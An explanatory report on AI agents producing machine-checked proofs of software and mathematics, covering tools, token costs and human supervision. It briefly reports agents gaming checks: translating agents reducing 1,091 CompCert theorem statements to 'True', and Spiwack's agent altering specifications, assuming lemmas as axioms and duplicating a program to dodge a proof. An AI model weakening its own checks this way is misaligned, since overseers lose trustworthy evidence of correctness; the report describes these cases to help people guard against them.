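- **Steps 5–6.** Claude proposes loop invariants and tests them in Python before trying to prove them.
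- **Steps 7–9.** Claude drafts the proof, gets each obligation through Dafny separately, and then reworks the file until Dafny accepts it as a whole.
- **Step 10.** The workflow saves the session so that later proofs can reuse what worked.

The lock also covers every definition the contract uses. Otherwise an agent could weaken the contract by changing one of those definitions.

The tests in step 6 address the problem that stopped agents on the unfinished Vero repositories. A condition can be true throughout every run and still be useless as an invariant, because it doesn't carry enough information from one pass of the loop to the next. The square-root program from earlier shows how. Suppose a faster version avoids multiplication by keeping (r + 1)² in a second variable, s:

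```
r := 0;  s := 1;
while s <= N {
    s := s + 2*r + 3;
    r := r + 1;
}
```

The condition r² ≤ N holds in every run, but induction can't prove it from that condition alone. The checker shows this by taking a real state, such as N = 10, r = 2 and s = 9, and changing it slightly, say to r = 3. The condition still holds, since 9 ≤ 10, and the loop runs again because s is still 9. This raises r to 4, which breaks the condition because 16 is more than 10. No real run reaches the altered state, but r² ≤ N doesn't rule it out. Adding s = (r + 1)² does. The checker can then drop one clause at a time and repeat the test to see which clauses the proof seems to need. These tests prove nothing, but they keep Claude from trying to prove conditions that are false or too weak.

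Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 algorithms in this way, mostly from graph theory. The files contain more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and over 2,300 lemmas, and a desktop computer can recheck them all in about 20 minutes. For 19 of the algorithms, the first complete proof came within about a day of the pseudocode. Ten took more than a month of calendar time, though the group left some of those untouched until it had found better techniques.

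The hardest algorithm that Wesselink and colleagues verified tests whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two nodes. John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan published it in 1973, and the proof covers a version that others corrected in 2000. The proof has 9,731 lines and took 14 days, and the researchers know of no earlier machine-checked one. They verified every algorithm they attempted except a related one that divides a network into parts that stay connected in this way. That proof had reached 16,658 lines and was still unfinished.

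Getting Dafny's solver to verify a proof was often harder than the mathematics. Dafny groups several proof obligations into one query, and an obligation that the solver can prove alone may time out in a group. In the proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which compilers use to analyse control flow, 36 obligations timed out. Claude hid most of the definitions from the solver and revealed each one only in the small lemmas that needed it. This removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by a factor of about 15. De Moura criticises solver-based tools for giving an agent only a pass or a failure, with no intermediate state to learn from. The experience with Dafny supports this criticism, but also shows that an agent can get round the problem by measuring where the solver does the most work.

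All 37 algorithms are well known and probably appeared many times in Claude's training data. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up the nodes of a network, Claude also had a detailed Isabelle proof to work from. The workflow starts from published pseudocode, so the results don't show how well Claude would verify an existing program.

### From Rust to Lean by automatic translation

Most of the important software already exists, and its owners are unlikely to rewrite it in Lean or Dafny. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a way to verify existing Rust code. The three work for the company Runtime Verification, and the Ethereum Foundation paid for the project.

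They targeted parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero. RISC Zero is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the certificate without rerunning the program. Plonky3 is a toolkit that supplies the underlying arithmetic for such machines. A bug in either could invalidate every certificate without anyone noticing.

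The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Translation.** A tool called Charon converts the Rust code into a simpler intermediate language, and Aeneas turns that into Lean functions. Each function either returns a value, fails or never finishes, so a possible overflow becomes an explicit case in the proof. A different tool, Hax, does a similar job for Rust code that engineers have annotated.
2. **Specification.** The engineers write a specification by hand, or take a definition from ArkLib or CompPoly, two Lean libraries of the relevant mathematics.
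3. **Proof.** The engineers write some proofs themselves, and use Lean's built-in automation and two AI provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, for others.
4. **Checking.** The Lean kernel checks every proof.

Aeneas makes the proofs much simpler by relying on the Rust compiler's guarantee that two parts of a safe program cannot change the same memory at the same time. The Lean version can therefore treat data as ordinary mathematical values, and the proof avoids the sort of pointer reasoning that took up so much of the work on seL4.

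The closest link to an independent specification concerns a step called folding, which halves the size of a polynomial. Any polynomial f splits into even and odd powers:

f(x) = e(x²) + x · o(x²).

For f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³, these parts are e(y) = 3 + 2y and o(y) = 5 + 4y. Folding with a random number β produces the polynomial e(y) + β · o(y), which has half as many coefficients. The program does not need the coefficients, because it can calculate a value of the folded polynomial from two values of the original, lo = f(x) and hi = f(−x):

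(lo + hi + β · (lo − hi) · x⁻¹) · 2⁻¹.

With x = 2 and β = 10, lo is 53 and hi is −31, so the result is (22 + 10 · 84 / 2) / 2 = 221. The folded polynomial is 53 + 42y, which at y = x² = 4 also gives 221. The real program does its arithmetic modulo a prime p, and Aeneas translates the formula into 13 arithmetic operations that could each overflow. Klaus and colleagues proved that none overflows if every input is below p and p² fits into 64 bits, and that the result matches ArkLib's definition of folding.

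But this theorem is about a simplified version of Plonky3's code. Aeneas could not translate the original function, `fold_matrix`, because it is generic (it works for many types of number), so the team wrote a simpler function for 64-bit integers and translated that. They describe the two functions as equivalent, but there is no machine-checked proof that they are, so the link between the theorem and the original code again relies partly on a model that somebody wrote.

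| Target | Translator | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plonky3: folding step | Aeneas | matches ArkLib's definition, no overflow |
| Plonky3: one round of folding | Hax | correctness of the whole round |
| Plonky3: choice of how far to fold | Aeneas and Hax | six theorems stated, of which Aleph proved two and four remained open |
| Plonky3: evaluation of polynomials | Hax | matches the definition in CompPoly |
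| Plonky3: arithmetic modulo 2³¹ − 1 | Aeneas | addition and multiplication, for a Rust model |
| Plonky3: two number systems | Hax | translation only |
| RISC Zero: check that an item belongs to a hashed collection | Hax | the check recomputes and verifies the hash correctly |
| 32-bit addition with carry | Hax | correct for every bit |

The AI provers contributed little of this. Klaus and colleagues credit Aleph with two theorems and Aristotle with none. Both theorems concern the function that decides how far to fold in one round, which returns the smallest of up to three numbers. Aleph proved that the result is never larger than the first number and, for rounds with no further input ahead, never larger than the second. This is mathematically trivial, and the hard part was working through the checked subtractions that Hax had added. Aleph did that neatly, with small lemmas that later proofs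 can reuse. The provers also handled simple arithmetic and branches in the code well, but people still had to find loop invariants, choose the right algebraic facts and write the specifications.

Aleph's two proofs date from February 2026, before general coding agents had completed whole repositories in the Vero benchmark, so they are a poor guide to what a prover could do now. The translators' limits may last longer than the provers'. The pipeline cannot handle Rust code marked unsafe, generic functions with constraints on their types, or calls into outside libraries. Klaus and colleagues also cite an analysis by Symbolic Software that found patterns for which Hax's translation differs in meaning from the Rust original, and they kept to simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider Hax reliable.

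Larger projects use the same approach. Microsoft uses Aeneas, Lean and AI to verify parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, and according to Lorica, experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions. Lean FRO (2026) describes Signal Shot, a joint project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. DeepMind's proof about Signal covers one small compiled program. A proof about the Rust source would complement it because the source proof could apply to every processor, provided the compiler is correct.

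### When the agent writes its own model

Translators accept only some programs, but an agent can write a model of nearly any program. In Lean Squad, an automated workflow from GitHub, agents study a codebase, decide what is worth proving, write the specifications, model the code and prove theorems in Lean. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that the agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three codebases with almost no human labour. They also found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

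The bugs are the more solid result, because anyone can check them against the autopilot's code. The number of theorems means less when the same agents chose the claims, wrote the model and proved that the claims hold for it. One result, for example, is a safety theorem about a separately written model of Raft, a method that lets several servers agree on a shared record even if some of them fail. An implementation of Raft could still contain a mistake that the model lacks.

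In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, popularised this way of working. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise parts of the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build applications on Claude. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fix bugs and race conditions (errors that occur only when operations happen in an unlucky order).

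Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a notation that describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps. A program called a model checker then searches the states for one that breaks a rule. In Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on that packages Cherny's method for coding agents, the agent then traces each violation to lines of the source code, reproduces the bug in the real program and fixes it.

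Suppose two tasks each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and then writing back a number one higher. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of those give the wrong answer. With three tasks of ten steps each, there are about 5.6 trillion orders. Each test run follows only one order, and repeated runs often follow the same one. A model checker can cover them all, because many orders lead to the same state and it needs to examine each state only once.

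If the agent's model treats "add 1 to the counter" as a single step, only two orders remain, both give 2, and the model checker finds nothing wrong, even though the real program still loses updates. An agent can confirm a violation in the model by making the program fail, but it has no comparable test when the model has no violation. Cherny's run could therefore find real bugs without proving the SDK correct, as Tolmach and Klaus also point out. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), who has taught TLA+ for years, welcomes the new interest but repeats an old warning that a correct design does not guarantee correct code.

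Checking a model also establishes less than proving a theorem about it. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, note that the main model checker for TLA+ explores only finite instances, so a check of a system with three servers would miss an error that needs four. A proof can cover any number of servers. De Moura describes Veil, a tool built on Lean that first searches for violations and can then prove a property in general. Its developers used it to prove that Rabia, another method for reaching agreement between servers, works for any number of them. They also found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification. For simpler protocols, Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes.

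Even a theorem that holds for any number of servers is about the model, not the program. A team can gain evidence that the program matches the model by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results, much as Anthropic compared its verified Python interpreter with CPython. Tolmach and Klaus suggest using formal models this way, as references for fuzzing and for tests after each change. Such testing shows a match only on the inputs that someone has tried.

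## What does a proof cost in tokens, and how fast is the cost falling?

Agents have proved small facts about C programs for about 50 cents each, while a proof about a single library binary can take hundreds of millions of tokens. Few of those tokens end up in the finished proof. Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens and contains 13 million lines of Lean, which works out to some 460 tokens per line. If a line of Lean holds 10 to 20 tokens, the agents wrote roughly 23 to 46 times as much text as they kept.

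### Where the tokens go

Much of the difference comes from reasoning and from attempts that the checker rejects. Rocq, for example, rejected most of AutoRocq's steps on the i² problem. Unnecessary theorems added little in the Fermat project, where the agents used 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they proved. But several early runs failed when the agents, after some progress, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those runs supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The six billion tokens seem to cover only the successful run, so the whole project used more.

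Rereading is another large item, because the agent harness sends the whole conversation again with every call. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each one adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but by then the model has read

2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2.45 million

tokens of earlier text. Providers charge less for input than for output, and usually less again for text the model has just processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. For this reason Yao and colleagues, who built CoCo-Prover, measure cost in dollars.

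The checker's output lengthens these conversations because an agent may receive a new page of formulas, like the one Frama-C produced for `hex2bin`, after every step. Open goals and source text made up most of the text-editing agent's input in the comparison with AoA.

Agents may also prove the same code more than once, such as the C library routines copied into each binary that Anthropic and Theorem verified. The Fermat project reduced this duplication with Prove2Me, a platform that stores a plain-English description of every theorem. Agents can search these descriptions to avoid repeating one another's proofs. Prove2Me also keeps a graph of dependencies between theorems, which the agents used to choose what to prove next.

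### Three thousand dollars for an unfinished proof

When an agent is stuck, failed attempts can use up nearly the whole budget. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes a case from research on Rust, where one part of a program can "borrow" data that another part owns. The researchers had two mathematical descriptions of borrowing and wanted a Rocq proof that they continue to match as a program runs. Claude proved most cases easily but struggled with `move`, which takes a value out of a variable and leaves an empty marker in its place.

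The existing definitions described the program's state as a template with two holes, together with the values that fill them. After a move, the proof had to show that the new state still fits such a template. Claude tried four approaches:

1. It worked directly with the templates, and spent hundreds of compilation cycles on different inductions and case splits.
2. It tried to prove that a filled-in value determines its template. This got about 90% of the way, then failed on an argument about sizes that Claude reformulated at least a dozen times.
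3. It split the problem into many cases. The ones with the holes in different variables went through, but after some 1,200 lines Claude was stuck on the cases with both holes in the same variable.
4. It replaced the templates with paths, which give directions to a part of the state. Two writes at paths that don't overlap can happen in either order, and this was the fact the proof needed. Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of groundwork but could not connect them to the old definitions.

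After four days, about $3,000 and more than 3,000 compilation cycles, Claude's proof still had five lemmas marked `Admitted`, Rocq's marker for a statement without a proof. Each cycle cost about a dollar and took about two minutes. A student then finished the proof in two days, building on Claude's path-based groundwork and with access to its notes on what had failed.

The author estimates that Claude proved 80% of the project's obligations quickly and cheaply, and that the other 20% used 95% of the budget. On those figures, a hard obligation cost

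(95 / 20) ÷ (5 / 80) = 76

times as much as an easy one, and still needed a human at the end. An average cost per obligation therefore says little about what the next one will cost.

Fiducia recommends stopping if an agent has made no progress after a day and $500. That rule would have saved most of the money, but it would probably also have stopped Claude before the fourth approach, which contained the idea that worked. A budget limit is more useful if the agent has to change its approach, or a person steps in, before the money is gone.

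### Costs at different scales

The actual cost of the Fermat proof is not public. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates it using a rate of $50 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, which is roughly comparable to the internal model that did the work. At that rate, six billion tokens would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem and 2.3 cents per line. The Next Web calls this an illustration, since Anthropic's own costs are lower than its list price. The estimate also leaves out input tokens.

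The same rates give a rough price for verifying a binary. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 instructions. At 460 tokens per line, that is about 280 million output tokens, or about $14,000 at list price. The token count agrees with the "hundreds of millions" for one library binary. All 180 million lines for the 123 libraries would take 83 billion tokens and cost $4.1 million. These are estimates of scale only, because proofs about machine code are repetitive and may need fewer tokens per line than number theory does.

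| Work | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One obligation from a small C program, by the LemmaNet agent of Zhao and colleagues | $0.48 | average |
| One Rocq theorem, by the RAIN agent | $0.52 | average |
| One small Lean repository from Vero, by Codex | $69 | average per run |
| The `move` case in Fiducia's proof, unfinished | about $3,000 | provider's charges |
| One library binary of 18,000 instructions | about $14,000 | estimated from the Fermat run, at list price |
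| Fermat's Last Theorem | about $300,000 | output tokens at list price |

Proofs of very different sizes cost similar amounts per line. Completed Vero repositories had a median of 1,077 lines of proof, so $69 is about six cents a line, compared with two cents for Fermat. The Vero figure is higher partly because it includes input tokens and failed runs. Large proofs are expensive mainly because they are long, at least when the agents finish them.

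Some large proofs can be done without a company's budget. Anthropic researchers also formalised Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents took three days and ran on three personal Claude subscriptions.

### How much routing and newer models save

CoCo-Prover saves money by matching effort to the difficulty of each goal. Yao and colleagues observe that most proof obligations about programs are routine, but a few hard ones determine whether the whole proof succeeds. Other provers tend to apply the same procedure to every goal, so they use an expensive model for steps that ordinary automation could do for free.

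CoCo-Prover first lists the goals that are ready to work on, which requires no model call. A language model acting as a router then groups similar goals, picks a group, and sends it to one of four specialists with a limit on reasoning effort:

- Deterministic Automation searches for a proof by fixed rules, without any model.
- The Proof Writer writes Lean and repairs it after each error.
- The Lemma Planner proposes helper lemmas that several goals could use.
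- The Recovery Reviewer looks at goals that have gone badly. It searches for a counterexample in case the goal is false, and otherwise compares the likely cost of going on with the cost of switching to another approach.

The last of these decides whether to go back, which Fiducia's author had to decide by hand. If it does go back, CoCo-Prover discards only the work that depended on the mistake.

In the theory behind CoCo-Prover, a run scores

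(1 if it proves the whole task, otherwise 0) − λC,

where C is the total cost and λ is a small positive number. Because λ is small, a proof comes first and the savings second. Costs count over the whole task, so an expensive step can be the economical one. Suppose each of five goals costs $1 to prove directly, or 30 cents with a helper lemma that costs $2 to prove. Using the lemma brings the total from $5 down to $3.50. With only two such goals it would raise the total from $2 to $2.60. The router's own reasoning costs money as well, so routing pays only if the mistakes it prevents would have cost more.

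Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover on five Lean benchmarks with three language models, giving every system the same theorems and spending limits. Its largest cost saving over Humanize, the strongest rival, was 30.9%, when both used GPT-5.6-Terra. No rival proved more theorems in any setting. The specifications and code were fixed in advance, so the comparison covers only the cost of the proofs.

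Newer models also use fewer tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly needed about 40% fewer tokens than Opus 5 to complete 18 of 36 tasks. Stopping at 18 avoids having to assign a token count to tasks that a model never finishes, but it also leaves out the hardest half, and in Fiducia's experience the hard part takes nearly all the money. Giving agents a shared workspace reportedly reduced token use by another 17%.

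If all three savings applied in full to the same project, they would multiply to

0.60 × 0.83 × 0.69 ≈ 0.34,

or about a third of the original cost. This is optimistic, because the savings come from different tasks and partly overlap. A shared workspace and CoCo-Prover's shared lemmas both avoid proving things twice, for example.

### The price of verifying a package collection

The largest published ambitions concern whole collections of software. Nix is a system for installing software that records exactly which packages each program needs, which makes it possible to count how many depend on a given library. An estimate attributed to Theorem puts the cost of verifying the encryption library OpenSSL at about $220,000. Nearly 16,000 packages in the Nix collection depend on it, so the cost comes to

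$220,000 / 16,000 ≈ $14

for each of them.

The $220,000 is at least a plausible order of magnitude. It is about 16 times the $14,000 estimated above for a binary of 18,000 instructions, so at the same cost per instruction it would cover some 290,000 instructions. That is about 145 for each of OpenSSL's more than 2,000 public functions, including the internal code behind them, which if anything seems too few.

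The $14 is each package's share of the cost of the proof about OpenSSL, and doesn't cover any proof about the package itself. The figure is right only if one proof can serve all 16,000 packages. The theorems about the 123 libraries can't be shared because each covers only the calls that its own test makes. A reusable proof would need a verification harness for OpenSSL, which Lim and colleagues expected to be too long to review properly. The estimate covers only tokens, so that review would cost extra.

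By the same estimate, covering 95% of the machine code in the Nix collection would cost about $134 million by the end of 2027, though this depends on how fast costs fall before then.

### Does capability double every two months?

The projection assumes that AI capability doubles every two months. The 14 months from late October 2026 to the end of 2027 allow seven doublings, or a factor of 2⁷ = 128. If capability doubles every four months instead, there are three and a half doublings and the factor is about 11.

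A model that can handle a proof twice as large may still cost the same to run on a small one. The estimate seems to hold only if each doubling in the size of proof a model can handle also halves the cost of a given proof. On that assumption, the $134 million would be about $17 billion without any progress.

Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured something closer to what the estimate needs. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, so it halves roughly every 3.2 months. Over 14 months that gives

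13^(14/12) ≈ 20.

| Assumption | Fall in cost over 14 months | Cost at the end of 2027 | When the cost reaches $134 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves every two months | 128-fold | $134 million | end of 2027 |
| falls 13-fold a year | 20-fold | about $860 million | September 2028 |
| halves every four months | 11-fold | about $1.5 billion | early 2029 |

A cost that halves every two months falls 64-fold in a year, nearly five times as much as Epoch AI's average, but costs on individual tests have fallen that fast. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Halving every two months for 18 months would have cut it 512-fold.

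Proofs about large programs will probably get cheaper more slowly than exam questions did. An exam question becomes cheap once a small model can answer it, but the hard parts of a long proof still need the strongest models, and a proof that no earlier model could finish has no earlier price for comparison. The 40% drop in tokens between the two versions of Opus allows a small check. It is a 1.7-fold improvement, or about three quarters of a doubling. At the same price per token, that would match a doubling every two months only if the two models came out within about six weeks of each other. For a doubling every four months, they could be three months apart.

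Better tools and reuse of proofs could make the cost fall faster, but most such gains happen only once. Even on the most generous reading, the three savings measured above multiply to less than a factor of three, but the estimate requires a factor of 128. About $1 billion therefore seems a safer guess for the end of 2027 than $134 million. The difference matters less to anyone who can wait, because the slower rates delay the lower price by only about 9 to 14 months, provided the trend continues.

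### What the same work would take in person-years

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They worked with Claude Code for 102 days, including the time spent building the proof framework. Their theorem is about the compiled binary and covers multiple processor cores, interrupts and power failures. They count about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

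The estimate of equivalent human effort depends heavily on whether it is based on proof length or program size. The seL4 and CompCert teams wrote 10,000 to 14,000 lines of proof per person-year, so 1.6 million lines would take 114 to 160 person-years. But seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, and at that rate xv6 would take about 15.

The answers differ because the xv6 proof has 240 lines for each line of the program, compared with 23 for the seL4 proof. Some of the extra length comes from hardware detail and concurrency, which the seL4 proof mostly avoids. Some is probably wordiness that a person would have avoided. The estimate of 15 person-years is closer to the labour saved, though it may be too low because xv6 raises problems that seL4 does not.

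Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, the project took them a little over half a person-year. The saving in labor is then about 27-fold measured by program size, and more than 200-fold measured by lines of proof. The second figure overstates the productivity gain because the agents write wordier proofs.

In other projects, the estimated savings depend heavily on which work is counted. Theorem's *lf-lean* (2026) translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. Models handled 97% of the statements on their own. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem compares those two days with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand and reports a 350-fold speed-up. The two days exclude the work of building the tool that generated the specifications, and nobody did the translation by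 hand to check the estimate.

The gain is smaller when all the working time is counted. According to Lean FRO, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs on blockchains. The project took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is about a fourfold gain, similar to that of the experts at Microsoft Research.

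None of these conversions includes the computer time for checking. An agent may compile its work thousands of times, which costs money even though it uses no tokens. In the Fermat project, Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files, partly to speed up compilation and save resources. Anyone who wants to confirm a finished proof independently also has to check it again on their own machine.

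The larger omission is human labour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the work in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totalling about three times the length of their paper. At the Fermat project's rate and list price, 1.6 million lines of proof would cost about $37,000 in output tokens. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, half a person-year costs $100,000. On these rough figures, their time cost more than twice as much as the tokens.

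## How many people does it take to manage a team of proof agents?

One person directed the agents that moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, and two directed the agents that verified xv6. Both projects kept records of what the people typed, so we know fairly well what work the agents left to humans.

*CompCert4Lean* sorts its expert's 1,071 messages by purpose. In 951, the expert coordinated the work, for example by assigning proofs, scheduling reviews or deciding what to retry. In another 117 the expert discussed or reviewed technical matters, and in only three did the expert propose a technical solution. One of the three was a tentative idea for repairing a theorem, which the agent corrected. On xv6, most of the prompts from Kaashoek and Zeldovich were also short assignments, such as "finish the consoleintr proof". The longer ones were what they call design rulings, in which they told an agent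 which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

*Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) gives similar counts for a long project in mathematics. People sent 440 prompts to the agents that wrote and coordinated the proofs, and 674 to a referee.

| Project | Duration | Messages from people | Messages per day | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert4Lean | 45 days | 1,071 | 24 | 12,435 |
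| xv6 | 102 days | 6,058 | 59 | 492, plus 2,765 sub-agent runs |
| Universal algebra | 90 days | 1,114 | 12 | about 2,260 |

Message counts understate the work, since a person may read for an hour before sending a one-line decision. The xv6 transcripts also show that it is hard to keep many agents busy. Up to eight sessions ran at once, but Claude's 2,153 hours of activity were spread over 1,272 hours of clock time, so on average only 1.7 sessions were running. Perhaps few proofs were ready to start at any one time, or perhaps two people could not direct more agents.

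### Splitting the work and fixing the definitions

After people have chosen a program and a property, somebody has to divide the proof into parts. Suppose a function `parse` calls `read_header` and `read_body`, which both call `read_byte`. The proof about `read_header` uses the specification of `read_byte` but not its code. Once all four specifications are fixed, four agents can work on the functions at the same time. *SafeJIT* (2026), which describes a verified engine that compiles programs as they run, calls specifications "the unit of parallelism" for this reason.

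Changing a specification late can mean redoing many proofs. If `read_byte` turns out to need a way of reporting the end of the file, both of its callers may need new proofs. If their specifications change as a result, `parse` may need a new proof too. Hundreds of agents working at once can waste a lot of proof work on one bad definition before anyone notices.

The CompCert port therefore began with definitions and theorem statements, split into 166 units, and left most of the proofs until later. Other agents then compared the translation with the Rocq original. In the first audit, they found 1,091 theorem statements that the translating agents had reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove in Lean. The files had compiled without errors. If proof work had started before the audit, agents would have "proved" all 1,091 and then got stuck on any later proof that needed one of them.

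Agents did this reviewing, but the expert had to decide how much of it was enough. Review and repair took 59% of the recorded tokens. Agents ran eleven broad rounds, and the last mistake with wide consequences turned up in the third. The expert could have stopped much sooner, but nobody could have known that at the time.

### Is the agent stuck, or is the lemma false?

During the proofs, the expert again decided when to stop, halting the automatic process with 471 of the 4,908 obligations still open. After that, each session worked on a single file. The expert opened fresh sessions when old ones grew long, extended time limits and told agents which files to finish, but supplied no proof ideas. The agents closed the remaining obligations in two days, using under 1% of the project's tokens. Some of the 471 had only been waiting in the queue, so this doesn't show that a little guidance lets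 agents finish hard proofs quickly and with few tokens.

One of the remaining theorems was false as stated. The theorem was that any floating-point number in standard form below 2^emax, where emax is the largest exponent, fits into the format. The Rocq original assumes that the precision is positive and smaller than emax, but the translation had left out both assumptions. The agents found a counterexample with a precision of 2 and an emax of 1. The number 1 is below 2¹, but the format requires its exponent, 0, to be at most 1 − 2 = −1. Lean checked the counterexample, and the agents restored the assumptions.

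The project allowed agents to change an accepted statement only on evidence like this, not merely because they had failed to find a proof.

Without a counterexample, a person has to judge whether the agent is making progress. In the unfinished graph proof by Wesselink and colleagues, the agent kept proposing conjectures without getting closer to the result. A discussion with the human supervisor led to the idea of drawing a graph of the dependencies between parts of the proof. The agent drew it and worked up from the bottom, with much more success.

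Such judgements are difficult even for experts. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Spiwack, whose PhD involved proofs about programs, wrote only the specifications and left the code and proofs to an agent. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack's first version was incomplete, which became clear only after the agent had spent a long time on it. When progress on a proof was slow, Spiwack could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised. By then one proof file had passed 7,000 lines.

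The agent also altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct. Spiwack advises keeping the important statements in a separate place, with at most trivial proofs beside them, so that any change is easy to notice. Spiwack did not do this for the SAT solver, and thinks writing the program by hand, without a proof, would have been quicker.

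The F\* team gives similar advice about structure. Its agents have written a verified garbage collector for OCaml, which can replace the standard one, and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Each comes with more than 100,000 lines of programs and proofs. The team warns that a badly structured project of that size can be more than people can review. It mainly recommends that people think carefully about abstractions, so that agents can work effectively and people can understand the result. Much of the older advice on organising proofs still applies. Spiwack found that people and agents have much the same need for small, well-isolated units that each do a limited job. In the parsing example, a reviewer can then read four short specifications and skip the proofs.

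### What human labour adds to the assurance

DeepMind's Signal proof took four weeks. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification the agents used, and lists nine main researchers. If all nine worked on it full-time, the project took 36 person-weeks, not counting the time it took to build AlphaProof Code. The true figure may be much lower, since a list of credits doesn't show how long each person worked.

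Review alone must have taken a fair part of that. At an assumed pace of 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines once.

GitHub's Lean Squad is at the other extreme, running on a schedule with almost no human labour. Its agents choose the claims and write the models of the code themselves, so it finds bugs but gives much weaker grounds for believing that none remain. DeepMind's theorems are about compiled code, and experts checked their statements. Most of DeepMind's additional assurance comes from these two differences, and both took people's time.

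The study of 123 libraries by Anthropic and Theorem has 15 authors, about one for every 16 theorems, though this isn't a staffing figure either. Adding another library needs little human labour, because its existing tests serve as the specification. People had to review the models of the processor and of Linux only once for all 239 theorems. The level of assurance is between those of the other two cases, since the theorems are about compiled code but cover only what the tests do.

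### What went wrong with many agents on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and since 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalise a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how, after early runs in which agents lost track of the project's state, Claude completed a formal proof before the community effort did.

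Agents are prone to this because each can keep only a limited amount of text in view. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), about a compression library, reports that a typical session produces a few hundred proof steps before it runs out of room. A large proof therefore takes many successive sessions, none of which holds all of it. Unless something outside the agents records what they have proved and what they still need, that knowledge is lost at each handover.

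Prove2Me, the platform that the successful run used, keeps such a record. As *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains, a project begins with a small core that people review: the goal, the definitions it depends on and the main milestones. Agents may add any other theorems they like. An agent that can't prove theorem A directly can submit a sketch showing, for example, that A follows from two simpler statements, B and C. B and C then become separate tasks that any agent can take.

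The resulting links form a dependency graph, which contains no loops because a proof may not rely on its own conclusion. A new agent can see from the graph which unproved statements are blocking the rest, without reading the project's history. Suppose B is the statement that a certain sum of two functions is continuous. Before proving it, the agent searches the plain-English descriptions of earlier theorems, and may find that another agent has already proved a more general version. The agent can then cite that theorem without recompiling its proof, and go on to C.

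With this arrangement, several dozen agents finished in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who helped design Prove2Me, provided the human mathematical input, which consisted of occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

The failed runs are not a controlled comparison, so we cannot tell from them how much the graph contributed to the success. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) reports good results with simpler methods. About 3,300 agents used shared files, version control and reviews of each other's changes to formalise a 500-page textbook within a week. They wrote about 130,000 lines, one hundredth as many as the Fermat proof, so ordinary programming tools may be enough until a project becomes very large.

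### From theorems to programs

In a software project, part of the graph is known from the start, because the code shows which functions call which. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) uses this to avoid needing a coordinating agent. Its system, CryptoProver, works on Rust code with Verus, which checks each use of a lemma against the lemma's statement alone. Agents can therefore use lemmas that other agents are still trying to prove. CryptoProver accepts the result only after checking the whole library.

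Searching for earlier theorems probably helps less in software verification than in mathematics. General facts about lists or machine arithmetic are useful in many programs, but an invariant about one program's memory is rarely useful in another. Separating statements from proofs matters just as much, because compiling can become a bottleneck. *SafeJIT*'s agents put noticeable effort into speeding up their builds, and a machine with 128 cores ran out of file handles when several agents were building at once.

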